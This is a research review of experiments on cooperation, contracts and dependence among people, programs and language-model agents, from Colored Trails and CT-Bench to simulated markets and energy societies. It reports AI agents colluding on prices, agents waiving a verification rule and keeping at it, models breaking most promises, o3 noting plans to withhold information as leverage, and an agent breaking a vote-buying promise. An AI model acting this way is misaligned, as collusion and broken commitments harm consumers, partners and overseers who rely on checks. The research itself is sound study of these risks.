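Automatic enforcement removes the temptation to withhold the last payment. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) let agents negotiate terms that a program carries out or another model interprets during the game. But an enforcer can only apply the agreed terms, so a caterer who promises too much in an uncertain market may still have to pay the penalty.

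### Agreements against outsiders

An enforceable agreement helps those who sign it, but they may use it against people who don't. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) defines *collusion* as covert or coordinated cooperation at the expense of competitors, consumers or society. The usual example is sellers who agree to keep prices high.

The traveler's dilemma in CoopEval shows how hard it is to separate cooperation from collusion. Tewolde and colleagues explain the game with a story about two sellers who set prices. In the "cooperative" outcome, both charge 5, the highest price. A seller gains 1 by dropping from 5 to 4, so a fine of 1.5 for charging less than 5 would keep both prices up. The models received only numbers, and the game has no customers, but a contract that earns a high score there would be a price-fixing agreement in the story.

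Agreements to collude can be fragile without binding terms. In the pricing experiments of *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), agents failed to coordinate on high prices when their number rose from two to five, or when some had a shorter time horizon than others. A contract could remove both obstacles, because a large enough immediate fine for undercutting deters each seller regardless of how many others there are or how little it cares about the future. Contracts could therefore stabilise collusion that would otherwise collapse, which makes the objection to them more serious.

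But withholding contracts would not prevent all collusion. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites research in which pricing programs learned to charge more than competitive prices without communicating. In February 2026, the testing company Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had proposed common prices to rival agents in a simulated vending business. Collusion can also continue after agents stop gaining from it. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) describes agents that were supposed to check each other's work but waived a rule they could not satisfy. They kept waiving it after the researchers removed the incentive, because they remembered earlier interactions.

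The enforcer of a written contract can at least inspect its terms. A platform that runs contracts for its users could refuse to collect fines that sellers have agreed to for charging low prices, much as courts refuse to enforce price-fixing agreements. But it can't stop sellers who coordinate without an agreement, or who move their contract to a platform that enforces contracts without checking them.

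Tewolde and colleagues recommend using their research with caution for this reason. Tewolde proposes asking who benefits from cooperation and who loses from it, instead of assuming that more cooperation is safer. He says the team is studying whether these arrangements can support useful cooperation without also helping agents to collude. He also proposes a *mechanism card* for each arrangement, modelled on the documents that AI companies publish about their models. It would list what the arrangement requires, what researchers have proved about it, which version they tested, how well it worked and what safety failures they saw. Those tests would have to include outsiders to detect harm to them, and none of the games in CoopEval does.

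## Experiments with players who lack what they need

CoopEval told players how many points each action would earn, so they didn't have to work out who lacked what. In *The Influence of Social Dependencies on Decision-Making*, Grosz, Kraus and colleagues (2004) instead introduced Colored Trails, a computer game built around shortages. Each player has coloured chips and moves a piece across a board of coloured squares towards a goal. Moving onto a square uses up a chip of that colour. Players usually lack some of the colours they need, so they negotiate and trade.

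The designers compare squares to tasks and chips to the skills those tasks require. But a chip is more like a resource than a skill, because a player can use it only once.

### How the board decides who needs whom

Suppose Red has four red chips, Blue has four blue ones, and each has a green chip for the goal. Both start at S and move to G one square at a time, across or down.

```
Nobody needs help    Blue needs Red    Each needs the other
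     S R R               S R R               S R B
     B R R               B R R               R B R
     B B G               R B G               B B G
```

On the left-hand board, each player has a route in its own colour. On the middle board, Red still has one, but Blue has to cross at least one red square. On the right-hand board, every route begins with a red square, which Blue can't enter alone, and then crosses a blue one, which Red can't enter alone.

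Suppose a player scores 20 for reaching the goal plus 5 for each chip left over, and nothing if it doesn't get there. On the right-hand board, each player can keep one chip or give it to the other player. Red's score comes first.

| | Blue gives | Blue keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Red gives** | 25, 25 | 0, 30 |
| **Red keeps** | 30, 0 | 0, 0 |

If Blue gives its chip, Red gains 5 by keeping its own, which is the same kind of temptation as in the favour game. If Blue keeps its chip, Red scores 0 whether it gives or keeps, because leftover chips are worthless to a player who is stuck.

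On the middle board, Red scores 25 without help. A one-for-one chip swap would get Blue to the goal but leave Red with 25. If Blue gives two chips for one, Red scores 30 and Blue 20, so both gain. The players have to find such a deal themselves, since nobody gives them a table that lists it.

### People who share, and programs that don't

Grosz and colleagues had 208 computer science students at Bar-Ilan University play 143 four-player games on larger boards with five colours. The students negotiated before sending chips, but they could break their agreements. The computer delivered all the chips at the same time, so nobody could see what the others sent before deciding what to send. If players cared only about their own scores and reasoned perfectly, no chips would change hands.

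On one board, all four players needed a chip from someone else. On another, one player was self-sufficient, and the other three each needed a chip that only this player could supply. In some games, a player's total also included part of the others' scores:

total = own score + *w* × (average of the other three players' own scores)

The weight *w* gives each player a stake of *w*/3 in each of the others. The weight was 0 or 0.1 on the first board and 0 or 0.9 on the second, so the highest stake was 0.3. The table shows the average number of players, out of four, who reached the goal and the average of the players' own scores.

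| Board | *w* | Others' chips hidden | Others' chips visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| All dependent | 0 | 2.53 (score 161) | 2.44 (156) |
| All dependent | 0.1 | 2.83 (177) | 3.30 (200) |
| One self-sufficient | 0 | 2.41 (142) | 2.60 (152) |
| One self-sufficient | 0.9 | 2.73 (159) | 2.61 (150) |

People traded even when they had no stake in the others' scores, but significantly more of them reached the goal when they had one. The size of the stake doesn't explain the pattern well. In later versions of the game, a chip was worth 5 points to a player who kept it and 110 to a player who needed it for the last square, so a player gained by giving it away if the stake was above 5/110, or about 0.045. A weight of 0.1 creates a stake of only 0.033, yet the biggest improvement came in games with that weight. People may have responded to the suggestion that the others' scores mattered without calculating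 how much they mattered.

Grosz and colleagues also asked 23 teams of similar students to write programs that could play the game. Eleven of the programs were usable. About half the teams had a scoring rule that included the other players' scores, but this made no significant difference, because few teams used the rule when deciding what to trade.

For comparison, the researchers wrote agents with three levels of cooperativeness. The low-cooperation agents never gave chips away. The medium ones traded but usually tried to get more than they gave. The highly cooperative ones agreed to almost every request and offered two chips for one if they needed help to reach the goal. Each group in the table has four players of one type, who have no stake in one another's results and cannot see one another's chips.

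| Players | All dependent: reached goal | Own score | One self-sufficient: reached goal | Own score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.53 | 161 | 2.41 | 142 |
| Student-designed agents | 1.2 | 95 | 1.1 | 70 |
| Low cooperation | 0 | 36 | 1 | 72 |
| Medium cooperation | 2 | 137 | 1 | 73 |
| High cooperation | 4 | 237 | 4 | 223 |

On the board with one self-sufficient player, the students' programs did no better than agents that never gave anything away. They sent more messages than people did and about as many chips, but many of those chips probably didn't help anyone reach the goal. A program that badly needed one colour might offer many chips of other colours that its partner didn't need.

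People and designed agents differed most in the self-sufficient role. Only 11 percent of people in that role exchanged nothing, compared with 81 percent of the designed agents. Among the people, 81 percent both gave and received chips. Grosz and colleagues count this as benevolent, since the player risked getting nothing back. But a self-sufficient player can also gain from a good trade, as Red does on the middle board, so some of these people may have traded for their own benefit. Those who gave chips and received none are better evidence of generosity, and they made up a larger share of players who needed no help than of players who did.

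To test whether highly cooperative agents do well only among themselves, the researchers grouped three of them with one student-designed agent. The cooperative agents did worse than they had among themselves. When all four agents were dependent, the cooperative ones averaged 193 points and the student-designed agent averaged 151. On the other board, the cooperative agents averaged 169, less than the 198 earned by the agent they were helping.

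Even so, the owner of the designed agent would have done better to replace it with a fourth cooperative agent, which would have averaged 237 or 223. But the designed agents traded clumsily, and a program that skilfully collected gifts and gave nothing back would have been a harder test.

### The same choice on a board and in a table

The way researchers present a choice can affect how generous people are. Gal, Grosz and colleagues (2010), in *Agent Decision-Making in Open Mixed Networks*, gave 32 people the same bargaining problems in one of two forms. Half proposed and answered trades on a Colored Trails board, while the other half chose from a table of the payoffs each trade would bring. In both versions, the computer carried out any trade the two players accepted.

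On the board, people proposed trades that would gain them 82 points and their partner 48 on average. With a payoff table, they proposed 98 for themselves and 36 for their partner. Game theory predicts an offer that takes as much as possible while leaving the partner slightly better off. People made that offer 57 times with the table and 13 times on the board. Letting board players look up the payoffs did not significantly change their offers, so the difference was not simply due to missing information. Experiments that use only payoff tables may therefore underestimate how much people help when they can see what somebody needs.

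Gal and colleagues then let players break their agreements. In each round, two players negotiated, sent chips at the same time and could move one square. People played either one another or a program that estimated how helpful and reliable its partner had been and adjusted its behaviour to match. The table gives the average score and the share of the promised benefit that players delivered.

| Position | People: score | People: delivered | Program: score | Program: delivered |
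|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each needs the other | 131 | 0.53 | 163 | 0.79 |
| Self-sufficient | 181 | 0.63 | 187 | 0.92 |
| Needs a self-sufficient partner | 102 | 0.41 | 82 | 0.74 |

Players who depended on a self-sufficient partner kept the smallest share of their promises, so needing a partner did not make people more reliable. Perhaps this is because a player who expects to get the missing chip this round has little reason to give anything in return.

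The program did best when both players needed help, reaching the goal in 90 percent of those games, compared with 67 percent for people. Across all positions, its advantage was not statistically significant.

An agent that follows game theory too closely can do badly with people. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (Kraus, 2016) describes preliminary tests of a program that played the equilibrium strategy in a game of this kind and never kept its agreements. It usually failed to reach its goal. A program that learned how people respond to offers and how they keep agreements did better than people in Lebanon, the United States and Israel.

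Kraus reports one exception, a version in which two service providers competed for one customer. The equilibrium program did better as the customer than people did in the United States, Israel and China. It asked for a lot, and the human providers accepted offers that people had rejected in other games. Kraus suspects the competition made them more willing to accept. If so, the customer was in the same position as Ana when Bruno and Clara both wanted to typeset her paper.

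### Language models that negotiate their way across

In July 2026, Wyse and colleagues adapted Colored Trails for language models in a benchmark called CT-Bench. Two players, Red and Blue, cross a four-by-four board, and the scoring is the same as on the small boards above. Each player has 14 chips of its own colour and two green ones. The best possible joint score is 140.

| Name in CT-Bench | Boards | Who needs whom |
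|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20 | Neither player needs help |
| Mutually dependent | 20 | Each needs two chips from the other |
| Asymmetric | 40 | Blue needs at least one chip from Red, and Red needs none |

CT-Bench uses the term "mutual dependence" for what this report calls reciprocal dependence. Each player wants to get its own piece to the goal and earns nothing when its partner reaches the goal.

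In the main version, players don't hand over chips when they make a deal. They promise to pay for a certain number of each other's later moves, and can refuse when the time comes. A player who reaches the goal first no longer needs its partner and has every reason to refuse. Wyse and colleagues compared these promises alone with three kinds of contract, which the players could negotiate before anyone moved:

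- a *code contract* lists the squares that each player will pay for, and a program makes the payments automatically;
- a *natural-language contract* is the negotiation itself, which another model reads at every move to decide whether the agreement covers it;
- a *points contract* transfers up to 20 points from a player who reaches the goal to its partner.

Wyse and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, two Llama 4 models and two Qwen 3 models, and instructed all of them to be selfish. The table gives averages over all 80 boards.

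| Arrangement | Joint score (share of maximum) | Both reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Promises only | 0.77 | 60% |
| Code contract | 0.89 | 79% |
| Natural-language contract | 0.75 | 57% |
| Points contract | 0.78 | 62% |

The code contract helped mainly because players no longer had to rely on promises. In another version of the game, where players swapped chips on the spot and so had little need for trust, code contracts raised the joint score only from 0.81 to 0.84.

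Under a points contract, each player benefits when the other reaches the goal. If Blue agrees to give Red 10 points when Blue reaches the goal, Red gains by using a chip worth 5 points to get Blue there. Red may still break its promise if it doesn't recognize this gain. The average score barely changed with these contracts.

### Why a written agreement could make things worse

On boards where each player needed the other, both reached the goal in 61 percent of games with promises alone, 79 percent with a code contract, and 46 percent with a natural-language contract. Poor enforcement doesn't explain the lower rate with natural-language contracts, because the model that interpreted the contracts wrongly approved only three of 1,155 moves.

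The code and natural-language contracts were also about equally good, both covering about 2.6 moves per game, or 1.3 per player. Each player needed help with two moves, so the players usually had to make further deals. After signing code contracts, they proposed 3.0 deals per game and accepted 1.4, compared with 1.4 proposed and 0.7 accepted after signing natural-language contracts.

Models often turned down further deals because they treated the contract as enough. They mentioned the contract in 94 percent of refusals when it was written in natural language and 74 percent when it was written in code. Wyse and colleagues conclude that the models relied too heavily on the written agreement. The format may have contributed, because both players saw a list of the squares a code contract covered before accepting it, and a gap is easier to notice in a short list than in a long conversation.

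### Who gains when only one side needs help

On the asymmetric boards, code contracts raised the weaker player's average score by 68 percent and did not significantly change the stronger player's. This is surprising because the stronger player could reach the goal alone and should have been able to demand favorable terms. Yet in 49 percent of these contracts, each player agreed to pay for the same number of squares. With promises alone, no model found a deal on these boards that left both players better off than not trading.

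The stronger player bargained much harder over points than over squares. In one negotiation between two copies of GPT-4.1, Red demanded all 20 of the points Blue would earn for reaching the goal, and settled for 18. On asymmetric boards, 39 percent of the points contracts gave points to only one player. A player can easily see that 18 points are better than 5, but to profit from a contract about squares, it has to find a new route and work out how many chips that route saves.

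The stronger player also gained more when it knew how much the other needed help. When two copies of GPT-4.1 could see each other's chips and routes, the stronger one secured a net 12.9 points on average, compared with 5.1 when they could not. A weaker player might therefore benefit from hiding how much it needs the deal.

### Partners of different kinds

In most of these experiments, a model played a copy of itself, so the results don't show what happens when a reliable agent meets an unreliable one. When players had only promises to rely on, Haiku 4.5 broke 1 percent of its promises to its copy, while Qwen-3-30B broke 94 percent.

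Wyse and colleagues also paired different models in a few games on the boards where each player needed the other. When Qwen-3-30B played Red and GPT-4.1 played Blue, Qwen kept 6 of its 102 promises and GPT-4.1 kept 34 of 43. Qwen averaged 51.5 points and GPT-4.1 only 3.2. A code contract raised Qwen's average to 65.2 and GPT-4.1's to 48.5, so even the model that had been exploiting its partner did better.

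Haiku kept all 81 of its promises to GPT-4.1, which broke about a quarter of its own. Both still usually reached the goal, but GPT-4.1 scored between 7 and 9 points more than Haiku.

Most of the results come from a single game per board for each model. Wyse and colleagues ran five games per board with GPT-4.1, and the same kinds of contract did better. However, the share of games in which both players finished changed by 10 percentage points under natural-language contracts, so the size of those contracts' effect is uncertain. The researchers also told the models the best route for each player, which made it easier for the models to see what each player needed.

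Newer models have since surpassed all six, but better models do not necessarily keep agreements. The more recent models that Sajja and Zimmermann tested often broke unenforced contracts with cooperative partners. The models were better at protecting themselves, breaking the contract in at least 89 percent of games in which the partner had broken it first.

### Three agents and a theory of exchange

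Colored Trails players need particular chips to reach a goal. In *Investigating and Extending Homans' Social Exchange Theory*, Wang, Zhang and Chen (2025) instead studied agents that could always earn something alone but earned more by combining what they had. They tested whether language models trade as the sociologist George Homans thought people do. Homans described social behaviour as an exchange of rewards. He proposed, among other things, that people repeat actions that have been rewarded, value a reward less when they have recently had plenty of it, and become angry when they get less than they expected.

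In every round, three copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet each received 15 units of a different resource. A single unit was worth 1 point, a pair of different resources 4, and a set of all three 9. The agents negotiated trades and then decided at the same time what to send, and they did not have to keep their agreements.

When the agents start a round with nothing else, each has 15 points if nobody trades. If each sends five units to each of the others, everyone has five full sets, worth 45 points. An agent that receives its ten units and sends nothing has five sets and ten spare units, worth 55 points. One that sends ten units and receives nothing is left with 5 points. The payoffs are in the same order as in the favour game, but here the agents expect to meet again for ten rounds.

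The agents began with small trades and exchanged more as they came to trust one another, but they broke more agreements near the end. They accepted 70 percent of proposals when they were short of the resource on offer and 23 percent when they had plenty. After another agent broke an agreement, trade fell by 33 percent if that agent had held back up to five units' worth, by 65 percent if it had held back five to ten, and by 97 percent if it had held back ten to 15.

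Wang and colleagues conclude that all of Homans's propositions hold among their agents, but they had already described much of this behaviour in the instructions. They told the agents to trade less with unreliable partners and to stop dealing with those that repeatedly failed to deliver, and mentioned that betrayal becomes more common near the end of the game. The reaction to scarcity is less obviously scripted, but it follows from the scoring. A unit that turns a pair into a full set adds 5 points and a spare unit adds only 1, so any agent trying to maximise its score would prefer the units it lacked.

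The researchers also told some agents to look after themselves and others to seek mutual benefit. The selfish agents broke more agreements and ended with resources worth 300 points on average, compared with 343 for the others. Only three people took part in the study. Each traded with two agents that were programmed to break their agreements in round 10 and send none of what they had promised. All three people kept trading afterwards. They still needed the other two resources and had nobody else to get them from.

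## Cooperation in simulated societies of programs and language models

Wang and colleagues' instructions had already described much of how their agents behaved. To find out whether cooperation arises by itself, researchers have to let agents discover it. They have tried this with random computer code, programs that learn from rewards, and language models. In each case, the researchers still designed the agents' world, so the results depend partly on what they built into it.

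### Programs that copy themselves

In *Tapes Together Strong*, Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026) began with 16,384 programs, each made of 32 random bytes of machine code for the Z80, a 1970s processor. The programs had no command for reproducing, so to spread, a program had to evolve instructions that wrote its own code over a partner's.

In each round, the simulation gives every program 24 units of energy and pairs it with another. The two programs share a block of memory that both can read and rewrite. Every instruction uses 1 unit of energy, so acting, interacting and copying all draw on the same supply. A program with more energy than its partner acts more often.

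One instruction, STEAL, takes energy from the partner, but a fifth of it is lost in the transfer. Suppose a program needs 11 instructions to copy itself and a theft takes 10 units. The table shows how each program's energy changes in a round, with A's change listed first.

| | B does not steal | B steals |
|---|---|---|
| **A does not steal** | 13, 13 | 3, 21 |
| **A steals** | 21, 3 | 11, 11 |

These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. In the main experiments, programs interacted in random pairs and could not remember earlier partners, so neither repetition nor reputation could discourage theft. Even so, self-copying programs evolved, and they rarely stole.

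To find out why, Jha and colleagues built a simpler model in which agents either always steal or never do. Two honest agents gain 2 each. A thief gains 3.5 from an honest partner, which loses 2, and two thieves lose 0.5 each. One agent in each pair then copies itself over the other, and their stored energy affects the odds of which one does. The outcome depends on when the model compares their energy.

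| Order of events | Which type takes over |
|---|---|
| Interact, compare energy, copy | Thieves |
| Compare energy, interact, copy | Honest agents |
| Compare energy, copy, interact | Honest agents |

In the first order, a thief can use stolen energy to win the right to copy itself. In the second, the theft comes too late to affect that contest. Both agents then end up with the winner's code, so the winner's type keeps whatever energy the pair has left. Two honest agents gain 4 between them, a mixed pair gains 1.5, and two thieves lose 1. Thieves therefore enter later contests with less energy. In the third order, a thief can steal only from its own copy, so theft doesn't benefit it, just as it wouldn't with a partner in which it has a stake of 1.

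Agents in this model don't need to remember anyone, because their stored energy carries the effects of past encounters into later ones. When agents could inherit any of the three orders, honest agents took over if mutual theft reduced the total energy or left it unchanged, and they kept a substantial share of the population even if mutual theft increased it.

The inefficiency of stealing does not alone explain the result. Jha and colleagues varied how much of the stolen energy reached the thief, from 25 to 95 percent, and thieves made up 17 to 21 percent of the population throughout. They also suggest that thieves who take too much starve the pair before they can copy themselves, but the evidence for this is mixed. Thieves made up 31 percent of programs when each theft took 16 units, 8 percent when it took 24, and 30 percent when it took 64.

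Random pairing worked well only when all programs received the same amount of energy. When some places supplied more energy than others, randomly paired programs stayed simple and short of energy, while programs that interacted only with their neighbours evolved more complex code and kept more energy.

Not stealing is a weak form of cooperation, since an honest program still destroys its partner's code when it copies itself. In another experiment, which came closer to joint work, programs could earn energy alone, by adding a number of their own to a random input, or jointly, by adding their partner's input to theirs. Each earned 6 times the usual energy supply if both solved the joint problem, and 5 times if both worked alone. If one solved the joint problem and the other then worked alone, the first earned 2 times the usual supply and the second earned 7 times. This is another prisoner's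 dilemma, but the programs mostly evolved to solve the joint problem.

These results also depend on programs being able to rewrite one another. A firm can't turn another firm into a copy of itself, so it has no similar reason to leave the other's resources alone.

### Learning to trade

Trade requires both partners to agree, unlike reproduction among the Z80 programs. *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Johanson, Hughes and colleagues, 2022) tested whether programs could learn to trade from scratch. In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a reward.

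Their simulated Fruit Market has apple farmers, who grow apples well but get more reward from eating bananas, and banana farmers, for whom the reverse is true. Farmers can also produce the fruit they prefer, but only slowly, so they benefit from trade but don't strictly need it. Sixteen programs learned separately, and ten at a time met on the map.

These programs had to learn how to trade, which economists usually assume farmers already know. They started without even the information that the other figures on the map had goals. Two farmers had to meet with the right fruit and make matching offers before either could learn that trade was worthwhile, and this seldom happens when actions are random. At first, the programs supplied themselves with both fruits. They later specialised and traded, and when the researchers altered supply or demand, prices mostly changed as economists would predict.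 In some versions, prices differed between regions, and a few programs became merchants, buying fruit where it was cheap and selling it where it was expensive.

The programs learned to use a market that Johanson and colleagues had built into the simulation. They could make offers, such as one apple for two bananas, and the simulation carried out trades when offers matched. The programs therefore had to discover trade, but they did not need to trust one another. Changes to the rewards, the trading actions or the design of the programs could help or hinder this learning.

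*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* simulates trade among eighteen copies of the language model DeepSeek-V3. Each agent produces one of three goods and benefits only from consuming the other two. Producing a unit lowers the producer's payoff by 1 and consuming it raises the consumer's by 3, as in the favour game. An agent that receives an offer can accept it, reject it, or cheat by taking the goods and sending nothing back. Agents are told in the prompt that they have no obligation to cooperate and should maximise their own payoff.

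Trade continued even without any formal arrangement. In the first 50 rounds, agents earned about 6.4 each per round. An agent that made two units and exchanged them for one of each good it needed would have earned 4. The researchers then gradually added programs that always cheated. When these made up 16 of the 34 traders, the original agents still earned about 5.7 per round. Over the whole run, they earned more than agents in four of the seven markets that had formal arrangements.

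Repeated dealings may explain why this seems to contradict CoopEval, where models nearly always refused to cooperate unless an arrangement encouraged it. Each trader in this market dealt with the same seven to nine neighbours and could see how each had behaved, as in a repeated favour game, and repetition raised cooperation in CoopEval too. The market study used only one model and ran each condition once, so the differences between markets could be partly due to chance.

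*Diagon* (2026) also leaves out fixed specialities. Its AI agents post jobs and do them for one another, and an employer can gain by underpaying. Some model families became mainly employers and others mainly contractors. Pairs that traded in both directions were far more common than random matching would produce. Employers with better payment records ended up richer, which *Diagon* attributes to the market driving out bad payers, but richer agents may have found it easier to pay.

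### High scores without much teamwork

Agents can do well as a group while hardly helping one another. *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2025) examines this in Overcooked, a game where two players cook onions and serve soup. Both players get the same reward, so neither can gain at the other's expense.

Biswas and colleagues list the conditions each action requires and the effects it has. One player relies on another if its action requires an effect of the other's action, as when one player picks up an onion that the other put on a counter. The researchers call this reliance *constructive* if the onion contributes to the goal and the players aren't just passing it back and forth.

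One study paired people with four programs designed to work with unfamiliar partners, in two simulated kitchens. The players had to work together to make soup in one kitchen, but either could make it alone in the other. In the table, an offer is any action by the person that the program could have built on, such as putting down an onion.

| Program | Kitchen | Score | Constructive handovers | Offers ignored |
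|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | Help optional | 76 | 1.9 | 70% |
| MEP | Help optional | 50 | 0.9 | 82% |
| HSP | Help optional | 41 | 1.4 | 81% |
| FCP | Help optional | 23 | 1.0 | 98% |
| COLE | Help required | 57 | 11.4 | 38% |
| MEP | Help required | 44 | 8.7 | 40% |
| HSP | Help required | 61 | 12.1 | 41% |
| FCP | Help required | 35 | 7.1 | 37% |

A score is good evidence of teamwork only if the task can't be done alone. Scores and constructive handovers had a correlation of 0.81 where players needed each other, but only 0.19 where they did not. When each program played with a copy of itself in the second kitchen, COLE and HSP both scored 120, but COLE's pairs made 10.2 constructive handovers and HSP's only 1.8.

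A player who can make soup alone may have no use for an offered onion, so ignoring the offer is not always a mistake. Biswas and colleagues also trained three of the programs with an extra reward for constructive handovers. The programs learned to make more of them, which shows that designers can train programs to rely more on a partner, but their scores on this kitchen task did not noticeably change.

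### When helping is free

The Overcooked programs had to infer from an onion on the counter that another player wanted their cooperation. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tested language models that could ask one another for help. The researchers divided 100 pieces of information among ten agents, all copies of the same model. Each agent always had two tasks. Completing a task required four pieces and earned $10,000 in the game. A public list showed which agent had each piece. Agents kept a copy of anything they sent, so they lost nothing by helping.

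In the favour game's terms, *c* is 0, so an agent that cares only about its own revenue has no reason either to help or to refuse. But the agents had instructions to maximise the whole group's revenue and to cooperate, so they should always have helped. A simple program that requested every missing piece, answered every request and immediately submitted finished tasks completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds.

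A model could do worse because it was unwilling to send information or was bad at requesting it and submitting tasks. Yadav and colleagues separated these causes by automating one side of the exchange at a time. When requests were automated, the model only had to decide what to send, so they took a low score as a sign of unwillingness. When answers were automated, it only had to make requests and submit tasks, so a low score suggested inability. The table gives scores as a percentage of the simple program's.

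| Model | Nothing automated | Automatic requests | Automatic answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 71 | 76 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31 | 86 | 26 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 |

The evidence of unwillingness is strongest for o3. It did almost perfectly when others always answered, but poorly when its only task was to answer. In 39 percent of its private notes, it wrote about withholding information or using it as leverage. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never did this.

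The method works less well for o3-mini. That model answered 95 percent of requests in the ordinary game, yet its score fell from 50 to 17 when the requests became automatic. An unwillingness to share should have lowered its score in both versions, so it may instead have had trouble handling so many automatic requests.

Two changes to the game also raised o3's output. A bonus of $1,000 for each piece it shared nearly tripled its output, which is consistent with o3 needing an individual incentive to share. But output also rose by 83 percent when the instructions told o3 to request what it needed, send what others requested, and submit finished tasks. o3 may therefore have underperformed partly because it did not identify unconditional sharing as the way to maximise group revenue.

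Hiding some information, including other agents' revenues, more than doubled GPT-4.1-mini's output but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's by 15 percent. Seeing this information may encourage GPT-4.1-mini to compete but help Claude Sonnet 4 coordinate.

Across the paper's eight models, general capability and output had a correlation of only 0.16. The results therefore do not show that more capable models cooperate less, although the paper's title suggests it. Newer models have since replaced all eight.

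### Large teams with different skills

Finding help is much easier when a public list shows who has what. *AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has no such list and gives agents different skills. Teams of 3 to 20 language-model agents carry out tasks in an online role-playing game. In one task, miners dig up ore and coal, a smelter turns them into iron bars, and smiths forge the bars into weapons. Each agent takes one action per round and has to learn by chat what its teammates have and what they are doing.

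The team succeeds or fails together, so agents have no reason to hoard iron. Even so, in tests by Shu and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash completed only 52 percent of the 100 main tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 45 percent, GPT-5 Mini 36 percent and DeepSeek R1-70B 20 percent.

| Arrangement | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Random actions | 5.7% |
| Team with a shared plan but no messages | 17.6% |
| Team without messages | 22.9% |
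| One agent with every role and item | 28.6% |
| Ordinary team | 52.0% |
| Team with a coordinator who reads all messages | 60.0% |

A plan written by people did not help agents who could not talk. Shu and colleagues suggest that these agents got stuck when a teammate failed to do its part, because they could not revise the plan. The benefit of a coordinator is less certain than it looks in the table, because the other percentages seem to come from about 35 tasks, and the ordinary team completed 54.3 percent of a 35-task subset. The comparison with a single agent is also hard to interpret, because one agent acting once per round gets far fewer actions than a team.

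The researchers used another language model to trace which actions contributed to each success. They conclude that less than a third of Gemini's actions contributed, but this average counts every action in a failed task as useless. In successful tasks, about 61 percent contributed.

Sending more messages did not reliably lead to more success. GPT-5 Mini sent 44 messages per task and Gemini sent 11. In a sample of Gemini's communication errors, 38 percent involved outdated or redundant information, such as asking about sticks for a staff that a teammate had already made. Another 16 percent involved confusion about roles, as when a miner asked the smelter for coal. These agents were cooperative but failed to track who needed what from whom, which is the information a dependence network records.

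### Energy for oneself or for the group

An agent that has run out of resources may have nothing to give in return for help, unlike an AgentWorld miner, which has ore to offer its teammates. *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026) studies this one-sided need in a group of five small language models. The models use energy whenever they write, and larger ones use more per word. They earn energy by answering multiple-choice questions and can donate it to one another. A model with no energy shuts down until another donates to it.

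The researchers told the agents to maximise either their own energy or the group's total. They ran each version five times for 30 simulated days.

| Model | Days active: own energy | Days active: group energy | Actions spent donating: group energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B | 30.0 | 23.8 | 29% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 30.0 | 30.0 | 3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 30.0 | 28.8 | 9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.0 | 19.2 | 13% |
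| Qwen3.5-9B | 5.2 | 10.4 | 0% |

No agent donated when told to maximise its own energy. When told to maximise the group's energy, the smaller models often revived the two larger ones, which caused Gemma to run out of energy in two of the five runs.

Hansen and colleagues call this self-sacrifice, but it was also a poor way to follow the instructions. A donation doesn't itself change the group's total energy, which rises only if the recipient then earns more than it uses. The two larger models earned back only 0.45 and 0.36 units for each unit they used. The rescues mostly moved active days from one agent to another. The five models' combined active days averaged 109 when they pursued their own energy and 112 when they pursued the group's.

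When the researchers removed the extra charge for larger models, nobody ran out of energy and nobody donated under either instruction. So the agents donated to rescue others, not to share energy more equally. In another version, agents could sabotage jobs for a small amount of energy. Only Qwen3-8B did so, four times, and only when told to maximise its own energy.

In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) gave agents tools for working, voting and transferring energy without telling them to trade or help. Each simulated world had six agents, all running GPT or DeepSeek models, and lasted 25 days. The agents started with 38 units of energy and used 3 per day plus a small amount for each call to the model. They could earn more by solving cybersecurity puzzles, but only three puzzles were available each day. At the average rate of calls, an agent that earned no energy would last about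 eight days.

In a test world without puzzles, agents sent 83 messages but never transferred energy. In the 12 main worlds, which had puzzles, they made 86 transfers. These averaged only about 1.6 units, but in 34 cases the recipient would otherwise have lacked the energy for the next daily deduction, and in 30 of those cases it survived the deduction. Zhang and Shang conclude that agents needed productive work before they would exchange resources. The evidence is thin, because they ran only one world without puzzles, and agents in two of the 12 main worlds made no transfers either.

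The comparison of leaders is stronger. Agents elected a leader in the same way in all the main worlds, but the leader assigned the puzzles in only half of them. In the rest, the system assigned the puzzles at random. Candidates promised access to work only where the leader controlled it. One agent promised another a puzzle in return for its vote, won, gave the work to others and later admitted breaking the promise. Leaders who assigned the puzzles increased inequality, but they also reduced the number of days on which nobody received work.

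This fits Emerson's view of power, since everyone depended on the leader for work and candidates could ask for votes in return.

In four further worlds, running out of energy had no consequences. Agents made only one transfer, compared with 41 in matching worlds where energy mattered, but they still competed for work and made 36 promises about it. The GPT worlds accounted for 39 of the 40-transfer drop, and the DeepSeek worlds accounted for all of the increase in promises. With two worlds for each kind of model, it is hard to tell whether these effects are general or specific to particular models.

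### Incentives, instructions, training or identity

Incentives affect some of these agents, since o3 shared more when it earned a bonus and GPT agents stopped giving energy away when nobody needed it to survive. Instructions matter too, since changing whose energy the agents should maximise was enough to start donations in the Energy Society. But Zhang and Shang removed the instruction to survive from four worlds and found little change in how often agents rescued one another. The agents still ran out of energy and could see what happened when they did, so the instruction may have added little to what they could learn from the world.

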